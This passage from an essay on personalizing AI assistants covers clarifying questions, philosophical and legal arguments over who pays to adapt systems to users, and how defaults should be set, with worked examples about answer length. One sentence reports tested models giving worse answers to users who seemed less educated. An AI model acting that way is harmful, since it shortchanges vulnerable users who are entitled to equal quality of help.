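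However, the test treats asking as the right response to every vague request. In the model by Park and colleagues, guessing is often better for the average user, especially when the answer would prevent only a small mistake. Zhang and colleagues also used a simulated user who always answered relevant questions. They acknowledge that real people may give partial answers or refuse to explain, so the gains in practice are probably smaller.

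Other researchers have begun to treat the user's attention as limited. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives AI agents a budget for interruptions and considers both how many questions they ask and how burdensome people judge those questions to be. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask better clarifying questions, and its set-up can compare different limits on the number of questions. It also notes that open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions take users different amounts of effort. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents working on several tasks share one person's attention, so an agent that finds a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with something else. A developer could use these ideas to reduce *c*, but would still have to check whether it fell for everyone.

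### What people do when a system asks

Real users don't always answer a system's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested assistants that asked people for more context about their health questions. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the next study, the assistant put its questions inside long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others took them as something to think about.

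The researchers then moved the questions into a separate column and compared this version with an ordinary assistant. The 130 American participants found the new version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but were neutral between the two on ease of use, efficiency and which they would choose next time. Conversations with the new version averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary assistant. People evidently valued being asked, but not enough to clearly prefer the assistant that asked. The new layout may also explain part of the difference.

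Questions can also change how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, with a list of requirements the answer had to meet. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three answers, and the researchers had deliberately made two of them fail a requirement.

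| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers that led to a request based on personal taste | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

After answering the questions, people felt better understood and had fewer preferences left to explain, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But they also accepted more bad answers from the system. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in the part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. For instance, someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might accept one suited to that, even though its mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive and the requirements said the lock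 had to be installed within one.

The experiment probably overstates how much a typical user gains from being asked. When the assistant didn't ask, it picked between the two options at random, while a real assistant would guess the more popular one, which would suit most people. The participants were also native English speakers, and half used AI every day. People who find it harder to read or answer a question might have reported more effort.

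The utility formula leaves out this effect on checking. In the ten-feature example, one person in 20 gives an answer that points to the wrong group, and the system then gets nearly everything else wrong. That person has the most to correct, but they may feel understood after answering a question and read the letter less carefully. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system run extra checks on the parts of its response that it asked the user about, which would move some of the work to the provider.

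## Who ought to pay for fitting the system to the person?

Better questions reduce the burden of teaching a system, but someone still has to bear the rest. It could be the user, the people the default already suits, the provider or the public. A closely related question, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s, is whether a fair society gives more to people whose tastes or needs cost more to satisfy.

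Three more tenants show where the answers differ. Iris wants every answer in verse, because she believes that prose deadens the mind. Omar needs short sentences and common words, because a stroke damaged his reading. Lani's first language has 5,000 speakers, and she knows only a little English. Suppose that an assistant serves all three badly, and that a developer would have to spend $500,000 on data, training and tests to serve any one of them well. (Current assistants can write verse and plain English on request, so for Iris and Omar the sum is purely illustrative.)

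### Are people responsible for what they like?

In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a wealthy man deciding how to divide his estate among his children. One is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, and one is a poet with humble needs. To make them equally satisfied with their lives, he would leave extra money to the blind child, which seems fair, but also to the playboy, which doesn't. Dworkin therefore rejects equality of welfare and argues for equality of resources.

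Under Dworkin's equality of resources, everyone starts with the same means and pays the market price for what they want. He measures what one person's life uses up by asking "how important, in fact, that resource is for others" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Dworkin*). Someone who drinks rare wine takes what others would have paid a lot for, so the drinker should bear the cost. Dworkin treats disability differently. He would give disabled people the amount the average person would have insured themselves for if nobody knew their own risk (Clayton 2000, *The Resources of Liberal Equality*).

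Iris would therefore pay for her verse. Omar would get help, since most people would presumably insure against losing the ability to read. Lani's case is harder because Dworkin counts tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as circumstances. Her attachment to her language looks like part of the person, but her lack of English like a circumstance. People who didn't know which language they would grow up with might well insure against ending up in her position.

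G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, disagrees with Dworkin about which disadvantages call for compensation. He thinks it depends on whether the disadvantage comes from choice or from luck. Both philosophers refuse extra money to Louis, who schooled himself into needing old claret and plovers' eggs, but Cohen refuses because Louis chose to develop the taste. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography, much as communities subsidize leisure facilities.

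On this view Lani has a strong claim, because people rarely choose their first language. Cohen notes that it usually comes with their upbringing, as religion does. Iris's claim depends on her history. If she took up verse last year, knowing what it would cost, she should pay for the fitting herself. For Cohen, the more people knew when they chose, the less they can complain. Few users know how far their preferences are from an assistant's default, let alone what the difference will cost them.

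Cohen also distinguishes what is difficult for a person from what is costly. Telling someone a damaging secret is easy but can be very costly. Daniel faces this cost when he explains about his visa. He has the time and the words, so a measure of his abilities alone would miss the burden. Clayton replies that a theory of resources can count anything one person envies in another, including freedom from pain. It could presumably count privacy too.

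If people can now overcome a disadvantage they did not choose, Cohen would subsidize their effort to do so, unless compensating them would be cheaper. If Lani needed 600 hours to learn enough English, her time would be worth $12,000 at $20 an hour. Adapting the system to her language for $500,000 would cost $100 per person across its 5,000 speakers. That is much cheaper than teaching Lani English, although English would also help her with many other things.

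### When a preference is expensive because few people share it

Lani's $100 has nothing to do with how demanding she is. Once a developer has paid the fixed cost, each extra user adds little, so the cost per person is roughly

fixed cost / number of people who share the preference.

Omar's share is five cents if ten million people need plain words, while Iris's is $10,000 if only 50 people want verse. Her share would also fall to five cents if ten million people wanted verse, even though her own preference would be the same.

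Rare wine gets more expensive as more people want it, but a software preference gets cheaper to satisfy as more people share it. Cohen uses a case like the software one against Dworkin. He supposes that fishing is cheap because many people fish, which lets manufacturers produce the equipment on a large scale. Paul, who loves photography, is then worse off than Fred, who loves fishing, because of what other people happen to like. Paul may be glad that he loves photography and regret only that it costs so much.

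Knight (2009) reports in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Dworkin later named these two complaints. Bad preference luck is the misfortune of having an expensive preference, and bad price luck is the misfortune that a preference one has is expensive. In *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), Cohen made clear that responsibility for the expense was what mattered to him. He also came to think that people can deserve help with a costly taste they chose to develop if it rests on a judgment about what is valuable, because asking them to give it up would alienate them from something deep in themselves. On this view, Iris's conviction about prose would support her claim to help, whereas for Dworkin it is the reason she should pay.

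Dworkin's reply, which Clayton sets out, starts from how people think about their own lives. He calls it "bizarre" to want compensation for the bad luck of finding Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. He makes an exception for tastes that people wish they didn't have, such as an unreasoned horror of tap water. As for price, he sees other people's preferences as some of the facts that determine what is fair, not as resources that everyone should have a fair share of.

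Clayton turns this reply into a test, under which people can claim to be worse off than someone else only if they see their own lives that way. Iris would not swap her love of verse for a taste for prose, so she can't complain that prose lovers are better off. Lani may not want to give up her language either, but she can still wish she also knew English, which is an ability and not a taste. So it seems possible to accept Dworkin's principle and still think that Lani should get help.

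If Dworkin is right that people choose their tastes because of deeper convictions they did not choose, then Cohen's position, which compensates people for unchosen tastes, ends up compensating them for every taste. Knight reaches a similar result by arguing that almost everyone who acquires a taste is acting on some judgment, even if it is only that trying new things is good. If it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgments, there is hardly any taste they should have to pay for.

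Knight suggests that acting on a judgment may reduce a person's responsibility by degrees. Arneson (1989) similarly thinks that people can be at most partly responsible for their preferences, because biology and society help form them. Partial responsibility is plausible, but a developer can't use it to work out what share of the $500,000 Iris should pay.

Thomas Scanlon, whom Cohen discusses, would look at what Iris wants instead of how she came to want it. A man may care more about building a monument to his god than about eating properly, but he has a stronger claim to help with food. By that standard, understanding an eviction notice matters more than getting it in verse, however much Iris wants the verse. Cohen answers that the origin of a taste still matters when two people have the same expensive interest and only one developed it knowingly. Scanlon's standard would be easier for a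 provider to apply, though, since nobody would have to investigate where a user's tastes came from.

### What people with a well-fitting default might owe

If Lani learned English, others would benefit too. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a common language but objects to how people share its costs. When someone learns English, native speakers gain another person they can talk to, trade with or hire, without doing any of the work. Van Parijs regards this as free-riding. He proposes that people contribute to the cost of learning in proportion to what they gain from it.

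For example, suppose that a million people speak language A and 100,000 speak language B. All the speakers of B learn A at a cost of $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. Each of them can now talk to a million more people, while each speaker of A can talk to 100,000 more. If we count gains this way, the two groups gain the same amount in total:

100,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 × 100,000.

Each group should therefore pay half, or $500 for each speaker of B and $50 for each speaker of A. Without such a scheme, the speakers of B pay everything. Van Parijs also suggests a form of repayment that needs no tax, in which people elsewhere use what English speakers have put online without paying for it.

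Critics doubt that native speakers owe anything for a benefit they never asked for. Robert Nozick had made the general point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining everyone over a public address system. He argued that a person who has enjoyed listening is not obliged to give up a day to run it. People also learn English mostly for their own advantage, and many would learn it even if native speakers gained nothing. A defender of Van Parijs can reply that native speakers do more than passively receive the benefit, since they build careers and businesses on other people's knowledge of English.

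It is less clear that Daniel, whose letters the default already fits, owes Ruth anything. When she teaches her assistant to write firmly, he gains no one new to talk to and his own letters stay the same. He doesn't benefit from her effort, so under Van Parijs's argument he has nothing to repay.

The argument is stronger when a developer reuses what people teach. The pooled ratings in PRISM-X, for example, could have benefited people who had rated nothing. When Daniel writes in English because the assistant handles Yoruba badly, his chats may also help train a model that serves native English speakers. A developer could charge all subscribers slightly more and pay the people who did the teaching.

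People who like the default also gain from sharing its cost with people who don't. Suppose a service costs $1,800 a month to run, however many people use it, and 90 of its 100 subscribers like the default. Each subscriber pays $18. If the ten who don't like it left, the other 90 would each pay $20. By paying full price for something that fits them badly, the ten save each of the others $2 a month. This is a reason to spend some of their $180 on their needs, but not an unlimited amount.

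Charging well-served users directly would be impractical. The default may suit someone for letters but not for health questions, so a company would have to keep measuring everyone's satisfaction. Cohen mocks this kind of intrusion with an official from the Ministry of Equality who asks, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?"

### A duty to adapt the system

Disability law already makes some providers pay. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines reasonable accommodation as the changes a disabled person needs in a particular case that don't impose a disproportionate or undue burden. American law requires businesses open to the public to provide aids such as captions or large print unless this would be an undue burden, which depends partly on the business's resources. A business can't charge disabled customers extra for these aids, but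 it can spread the cost over everyone's prices. American courts disagree about how far the rules cover businesses that exist only online.

Omar would have a good case wherever such a law covers AI services. Iris would have no case, and Lani would need some other law, because speaking a small language is not a disability. Under accommodation law, it also doesn't matter whether Omar ignored his doctor's warnings before his stroke, but by Cohen's 1989 standard, recklessness would weaken his claim.

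An accommodation usually begins with a request, so Omar has to know that he can ask and may have to say something about his health. In *Ability-Based Design* (2011), Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues propose that designers instead start from what a person can do, and respond to poor performance by changing the system rather than the user. One of their examples is SUPPLE, software that builds an interface to suit a person's measured ability to point, click and drag. In a 2008 test, people with motor impairments worked about 26% faster and made 73% fewer errors with these interfaces than with ordinary ones. The participants first had to complete a set of movement tests, so adapting the system still took some effort from them.

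An assistant could similarly notice that Omar keeps asking for the same explanation and start using shorter sentences, but it would have to keep the content complete. Some of the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested adapted harmfully, giving worse answers to users who seemed less educated.

One objection to making providers pay is that they will pass the cost on to subscribers. A company with ten million subscribers could recover $500,000 by charging each one five cents once. The duty would then spread the cost over all of them, including those who like the default, and nobody would need to measure who was satisfied. That seems to be a point in its favour, although any price rise is hardest on people who can barely afford the service. For a company with 10,000 subscribers, the same project would cost $50 per subscriber, which is why the limit on undue burden matters.

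A more serious objection is that a strong duty can lead businesses to avoid the people it was meant to help. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, employment fell sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40. They thought the law was a likely cause.

An AI provider has less reason than an employer to turn away one person, but it can decline to support a whole language. If 500 of the 5,000 people who speak Lani's language subscribed at $20 a month, they would pay $120,000 a year. A company that had to spend $500,000 before accepting them might well turn them away. An undue-burden limit would let the company accept them without adapting the system, but Lani would still hardly be able to use the assistant. The limit gives the least protection to people whose needs are expensive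 because few others share them.

Providers could also have a cheaper duty to let users bring their own tools. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who are entitled to use an online service should normally be free to use it through an AI agent, and that platforms should restrict these agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available. At present, platforms can often ban agents in their terms of service. If Omar had an agent that rewrote web pages in plain words, his landlord would only have to let the agent use the tenants' website, not redesign it, though somebody would still have to pay for the agent.

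### What taxes could pay for

Public money could make the most difference for Lani. Any number of developers could use the same collection of texts and recordings in her language without adding to the cost of making it. A company is unlikely to earn back that cost from 5,000 people, but a government could pay it once and let everyone use the collection. Public money could also fund classes for people who struggle to write instructions, and a basic service for people who can't afford a subscription.

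In 2023, Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and 40 volunteers helped train the model. Efforts like this can leave the public paying to improve a product that a company then sells back to it. Governments can reduce this problem by making the data they fund free for everyone to use, including developers of models that people can run themselves.

Taxes also take money from people who never use AI. It would be hard to explain to a cleaner without a phone why she should help pay for Iris's verse. Public funding would be easier to justify for a service that people need to deal with hospitals or the benefits office, so the case for it depends on how necessary AI becomes.

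In the August 2026 version of *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency. The idea builds on John Rawls's theory of primary goods, things such as income and basic liberties that people need whatever else they want from life. AI agents may become primary goods too, since the same agent could help one person claim a benefit and another organize a campaign. Everyone would then be entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent that worked well enough to be useful to them, even if other people had better ones. Sharp and colleagues call the idea promising but don't offer a full account of what a fair distribution would be.

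They also point out that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice. Access to an assistant that only polishes letters seems less urgent than access to a lawyer. But if public services began to expect people to use AI agents, someone without a good one could lose access to things they are already entitled to.

The same agent would help some people more than others. Cohen describes Amartya Sen's objection to Rawls that people need different amounts of the same goods to meet the same needs. A free agent that worked best in English would do much more for Ruth than for Lani. Sharp and colleagues partly allow for this, because they want agents to be effective across the population. To meet that standard for Lani, a government would have to pay for work on her language as well as for her subscription.

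It would also have to decide whether to run a public agent or subsidize private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. Subsidies for individual users would preserve more competition, but $20 a month for each speaker might not persuade any company to support Lani's language.

### Where the positions meet

All these positions leave some of the burden on the user. Dworkin and Cohen both refuse to pay for Louis's claret, disability law limits what it asks of providers, and universal basic agency promises a good enough agent rather than a perfect fit. All of them also give Omar the strongest claim of the three tenants. Dworkin would help him because he has lost an ability, and Cohen because he did not choose to lose it, assuming he wasn't reckless. A developer can therefore make plain words easy to get without first settling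 the whole argument.

Iris and Lani are harder cases, and some of the disagreement about them depends on facts researchers could establish. They could compare the burden of adapting a system with the burden on people of adapting themselves, including the time they spend and what they have to reveal. Under Cohen's rule, that comparison determines what kind of help people should get for an unchosen disadvantage. Researchers could also test whether one group's corrections improve the default for everyone else. If the corrections don't, people who like the default have little reason to contribute under Van Parijs's argument.

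To choose between providers and taxpayers, it would help to know how much of the cost is fixed and how companies would respond to a duty to pay. If most of the cost is a one-off expense of serving a small group, public funding makes more sense. If the group is large and companies would raise prices only slightly, a duty on providers could work well, but not if they would withdraw the service. The easier it is for people to get housing, health care and benefits without using AI, the weaker the case for treating an agent as something everyone is owed.

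No measurement can show whether Iris's love of verse is her own responsibility or bad luck. But her bill also depends on the technology. If a model can write good verse after one line of instruction, there is almost no cost for her, the provider and the taxpayer to divide.

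## How should the default be set?

Until someone adapts an assistant to a particular user, that user has to use it as it comes, and some people who could change it never get round to it. A provider therefore has to choose a default for everyone, knowing that some people will keep it even if it suits them badly.

### Why defaults matter

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically unless they opted out. Until then, employees had to sign up. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of the earlier group and 86% of the later group belonged to the plan.

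The default also affected how much people saved. The company started everyone at 3% of pay, and 76% of plan members hired after the change were saving exactly that, compared with about 10% of members hired earlier. Many of the newer members would otherwise have saved nothing. But about 12% of the new employees would probably have joined anyway and picked another rate, usually a higher one, so the default led most of that group to save less.

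*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from several fields, including health and shopping. In yes-or-no choices, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default than when they had to ask for it. The effect varied a lot. It was clearly positive in 46 cases and unclear in ten, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes recent results as smaller and less consistent than the early ones.

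People might keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because they see it as what they already have, or because changing it takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how far each reason applied in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort ratings were not significantly related to the size of the effect, although few of the studies varied effort much. If the same holds for AI assistants, a simpler settings menu may do little for users who assume that experts have already chosen the best answer length.

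Some people are also much more likely than others to go along with a default. For *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) gave 825 people five financial decisions that each had a correct answer, such as which credit card debt to repay first. The survey randomly preselected the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. People chose correctly 78% of the time when the default was correct, 71% when there was no default and 62% when the default was wrong.

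The effect was more than twice as large for people in the lower half of a scale that combined education, occupation and income. Financial knowledge and skill with numbers seemed to explain most of this difference. On three other questions, which were matters of taste such as which laptop to buy, people with lower status or less knowledge were also more likely to keep the preselected option.

This makes a good default more valuable, and a bad one more harmful, for the people who know least. Suppose that 80% of well-informed people and 60% of poorly informed people choose well on their own, and that a default moves the well-informed by 5 points and the poorly informed by 11. A good default raises the figures to 85% and 71%, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 14, while a bad one lowers them to 75% and 49%, widening the gap to 26.

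Asking people whether a default influences them would not reveal any of this, because participants expected to do about equally well whether the preselected answer was right (65%) or wrong (64%).

### How far pensions resemble chatbots

The pension figures are weak evidence about AI assistants. A saver may not find out until retirement that 3% was too little, while Ruth sees immediately that her letter is too soft and can fix it with a few words. So people should be less likely to stick with a chatbot's defaults. But a pension form lists the alternatives, while a soft letter doesn't show Ruth the firm one the assistant could have written. A choice on a pension form also lasts for years, whereas a correction in a chat usually lasts only as long as the chat.

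Pension designers also have the advantage that most employees gain from saving something, whereas no single tone or length of letter is good for nearly everyone. The closest comparison is the taste questions in the study by Mrkva and colleagues, but those involved hypothetical purchases in a survey. People probably keep a chatbot's defaults too, especially those who know least about the software. Nobody outside the companies knows how strong the effect is, because the companies don't publish how many people change their settings.

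### A hundred users and two lengths of answer

Rules for choosing a default are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose that 80 users want long answers and 20 want short ones. Getting the wrong length causes any user 3 units of inconvenience over a year. Changing the setting causes 1 unit for a user who wants long answers and 4 for a user who wants short ones, perhaps because many users who want short answers are reading the settings menu in a second language.

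A user changes the setting only if that costs less than putting up with the wrong length. The total loss under a default is therefore

number of users it does not fit × the smaller of 3 and their cost of changing it.

| Default | Who changes the setting | Who stays misfitted | Total loss | Total loss if changing costs short-answer users 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Nobody | The 20 who want short answers | 60 | 40 |
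| Short answers | The 80 who want long answers | Nobody | 80 | 80 |
| A random mix, 80% long and 20% short | Nobody | Everyone, some of the time | 96 | 88 |
| None: everyone must choose | All 100 choose | Nobody | 160 | 120 |

The row for the random mix assumes that getting the wrong length a fifth of the time is a fifth as bad as always getting it. The last row assumes that choosing takes as much effort as changing the setting.

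Halving the effort short-answer users need to change the setting, from 4 to 2, matters most when long answers are the default. All 20 of them now change it, because an effort of 2 is less than the loss of 3 from putting up with long answers. Nobody is left with the wrong answer length, and the total burden falls by a third. Reducing the effort only to 3.5 would have achieved nothing, because it would still have exceeded that loss. A provider that simplified the menu slightly and saw nobody use it could wrongly conclude that everyone liked long answers.

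### The majority or the worst-off

Making long answers the default serves the majority and gives the lowest total loss in the table, but the whole loss falls on the 20 people who find the setting hardest to change. The majority's choice doesn't always give the lowest total. If 30 of the 100 users wanted short answers, the total loss would be 90 with a long default and 70 with a short one. With these losses per user, a short default gives the lower total once more than a quarter of users want short answers.

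A developer could instead try to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build this aim into training. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then refit each reward model on its own group, and repeat both steps until the groups settle. The assistant they aim for is

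π* = arg max_π [ min_u F_u(π) − λ D(π, π_ref) ].

F_u(π) is the average score that group *u*'s reward model gives to the answers of assistant π. The last term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model π_ref. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the assistant to raise that score.

In a small test with GPT-2, a model from 2019, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. A review can easily be both, so neither preference had to be sacrificed.

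Chakraborty and colleagues also tested simulated users with opposite tastes, including one group that wanted concise answers and another that wanted very detailed ones. With a ten-to-one majority in the data, ordinary training produced answers that beat the original model's 54% of the time by the majority's standard and 46% by the minority's. With the new method, those rates were 54.5% and 56%. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. Some of the gain probably came from improvements that both groups liked, since an answer can't be both much shorter and much longer than the original.

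No answer suits all hundred users. Without the penalty for drifting, the formula would have the assistant write long answers half the time and short ones half the time, regardless of the size of each group. Wrong lengths would then cause a loss of 1.5 per person in each group. The 80 users who want long answers would change the setting at a loss of 1 each, and the other 20 would put up with the mix, for a total loss of 110.

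A short default would protect the worst-off better, since nobody would lose more than 1. The formula doesn't reflect this because it scores the answers without accounting for what people can do about them. A developer who wants to help the worst-off also has to count the effort of changing the setting.

Looking only at the worst-off person can also lead to absurd results. If 99 users wanted long answers and one wanted short ones, this rule would still choose a short default, and 99 people would each lose 1 to spare one person a loss of 3. Adding up the squares of the losses, a milder form of inequality aversion, avoids this. With 80 and 20 users, the squares come to 180 for a long default and 80 for a short one, so this rule chooses short. With 99 and one, they come to 9 and 99, so it chooses long. The choice of rule matters less when the setting is easier to change. If short-answer users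 lost only 2 by changing it, for example, the original case would be a tie at 80.

### Giving several views, or matching the spread of opinion

An assistant can also present several answers instead of choosing one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public currently finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. For example, someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss might get a reply that mentions both prayer and a secular support group.

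A default that presents the range of reasonable answers needs no information about the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, so it is feasible with modest resources. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that this is difficult for models.

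The method also needs long answers, so it isn't neutral between the hundred users. The nearest equivalent for them is a short summary followed by the full answer. If each person loses 0.5 by skipping the unwanted part, the total loss is 50, compared with 60 for a long default. Once short-answer users can change the setting at a loss of 2 each, the long default's total loss falls to 40, making it the better option again. Providing both versions also makes no sense for a letter to a landlord, because Ruth can't send a firm one and a soft one together.

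Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A researcher simulating a survey needs this, but someone who wants help with a task gets, in effect, an answer drawn at random. The random mix in the table loses 96, split equally between the two groups even though one is four times as large as the other. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match.

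### Defaults by region or language

A provider could set different defaults for different places. This is a form of steerable pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues' term for a model's ability to faithfully reflect a given perspective. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* classes both personalization and cultural adaptation as steerable pluralism. The two differ in who does the steering, because a user who gets short answers based on her country has not chosen them the way a user who asks for them has.

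Regional defaults work well if preferences vary by region. Suppose that 80 of the 100 users live in one region, where 6 want short answers, and 20 live in another, where 14 do. If the default is long in the first region and short in the second, the 6 people who want short answers in the first region lose 3 each, and the 6 who want long answers in the second lose 1 each by changing the setting. The total loss is 24, compared with 60 under a single long default.

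Now suppose the provider relied on a stereotype, and only four of the 20 people in the smaller region want short answers. The same regional defaults then cost 64, slightly more than giving everyone long answers by default. The 16 people there who want long answers have to correct an assumption based on where they live.

Kirk and colleagues warn that assumptions based on geography or demographics can sort people into categories without their consent. Sorensen and colleagues worry that labels can oversimplify people's views. Meta found a wide range of values within each of five countries, which is a practical reason for the same caution. A provider can safely assume that most people who write in Italian want answers in Italian, but it has much less reason to assume that they want answers that reflect Catholic values.

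### Requiring everyone to choose

Requiring an active choice avoids the need to guess what people want. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied an American financial services company that required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. In November 1997, the company replaced the form with a telephone number to call if they wanted to enrol. After three months in the job, 69% of those given the form were members, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The second group took 30 months to catch up.

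The form didn't favour either answer, so most of the difference was probably delay. Carroll and colleagues build delay into a mathematical model of when to require a choice. A simplified version of their formula is

expected loss = *c* + *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *m* is what a bad default costs a person each week, *p* is the chance that they change it in a given week, and *c* is the effort of changing it.

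Suppose soft letters cause Ruth a loss of 1 each week, changing the setting causes a loss of 1, and she has a 10% chance of changing it in any week. Her expected loss is 10, made up of 1 for changing the setting and 9 for the soft letters she gets before then. Requiring users to choose at sign-up, at a loss of 3 each, would leave Ruth 7 better off and Daniel, who likes soft letters, 3 worse off. It would lower the average loss if more than 30% of users are like Ruth. But if she had a 50% chance of changing the setting each week, her expected loss under the default would be only 2, and requiring a choice would leave both of them worse off.

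Requiring people to choose works better than setting a default when they want different things and tend to put off changing settings. If they want much the same thing and act fairly promptly, a default in the middle of the range is best. If tastes vary widely and people delay only a little, the best default may be towards one end of the range. Such a default suits some people well and is so wrong for others that they change it at once, whereas they might put up with a moderate default for years. The best default is therefore not always the one that fewest people change.

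Whether to ask people or set a default also depends on what they know. Carroll and colleagues think that employees usually know better than a planner how much they should save, but not how to invest it, so they would ask employees how much to save and set a default for the investments. An assistant could similarly ask whether users want firm or gentle letters and keep defaults for more technical settings. It would probably get better answers after a user had seen a few drafts than on the first screen.

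Sending all hundred users to the settings menu costs 160, the highest total in the table. Asking a single question with two sample answers would take less effort. It would cost less than the long default if the average cost of answering were below 0.6, or below 0.4 if short-answer users could change the setting at a cost of 2.

The provider could also ask a random sample of users and use their answers to set the default for everyone else. *The Limits of Defaults* reports an organ donation study in which 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, but only 42% did when refusal was the default. The forced choice showed that the donation default was closer to what people picked for themselves.

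### Giving the right party a reason to speak up

Another rule is to choose the default that takes the least effort to leave for the people it fits worst. This rule selects short answers, because leaving that default takes 1 unit of effort for each person who dislikes it, while leaving a long default would take 4. The total loss is 80. If the effort for short-answer users halves to 2, the rule still selects short answers, with a loss of 80, although a long default would then bring the loss down to 40. Like the worst-off rule, this rule ignores how many people have to switch.

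The advantage of the short default is that it gives the provider more information. Under the long default, nobody changes the setting, so the provider sees 100 identical accounts. Under the short default, the 80 people who want long answers change the setting and the 20 who want short answers leave it alone, so the provider learns what everyone wants. It could use that knowledge in other products or when it next revises the default.

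The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner made a related argument about contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract doesn't cover something, courts often supply the term that most people would have agreed to. They argued that courts should sometimes instead supply a term that the better-informed party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to raise the subject. For example, a contract between a homeowner and an estate agent may not specify who keeps the deposit if a buyer backs out. The agent knows the rule but the homeowner probably doesn't, so if the rule favours the homeowner, an agent who wants a share has to bring it up.

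Users know their own tastes, but the company knows which settings exist and what each one earns it. A company that charged by the word would gain from long answers, so this rule would make short answers the default. The company would then want to tell everyone about the longer setting. If its reminder cut the effort of changing for long-answer users from 1 to 0.5, the total loss would fall from 80 to 40. A company that charged a flat subscription might prefer short answers because they are cheaper to produce, so the rule would make long answers the default. The rule doesn't help with settings in which the company has no stake, such as how firm a letter is.

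The default is easier to set for personal data. If a company benefits from remembering what users tell it, leaving memory off at first gives it a reason to explain the feature and ask permission to turn it on. This would protect the people who know least about the settings without their doing anything, though they would miss a useful feature if the company explained it poorly.

### What the companies' rules say

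In the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, nobody outside the company can override the top-level rules, but context alone can override the guidelines on length. The Spec lists reasons for longer answers, such as giving people something complete and immediately usable, and for shorter ones, such as not wasting their time, but it doesn't set one default length. On contested subjects, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly, which resembles Overton pluralism.

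Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates a few fixed limits from adjustable defaults. Businesses that build products on Claude can change the defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can change them further within the limits the business sets, for instance by asking for crude language or harsh feedback. Claude is supposed to scrutinize requests to loosen a default more than requests to be more careful, so cautious users have an easier time than those who want something blunter. Under the constitution, Claude should also give balanced information on political questions but avoid false balance.

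For risky requests, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall, which is close to choosing the lowest total loss. Neither document has a comparable rule for everyday matters such as tone and length. Neither sets a standard for how easy a default should be to change, although the right to ask for short answers helps little if a user would lose 4 by asking.

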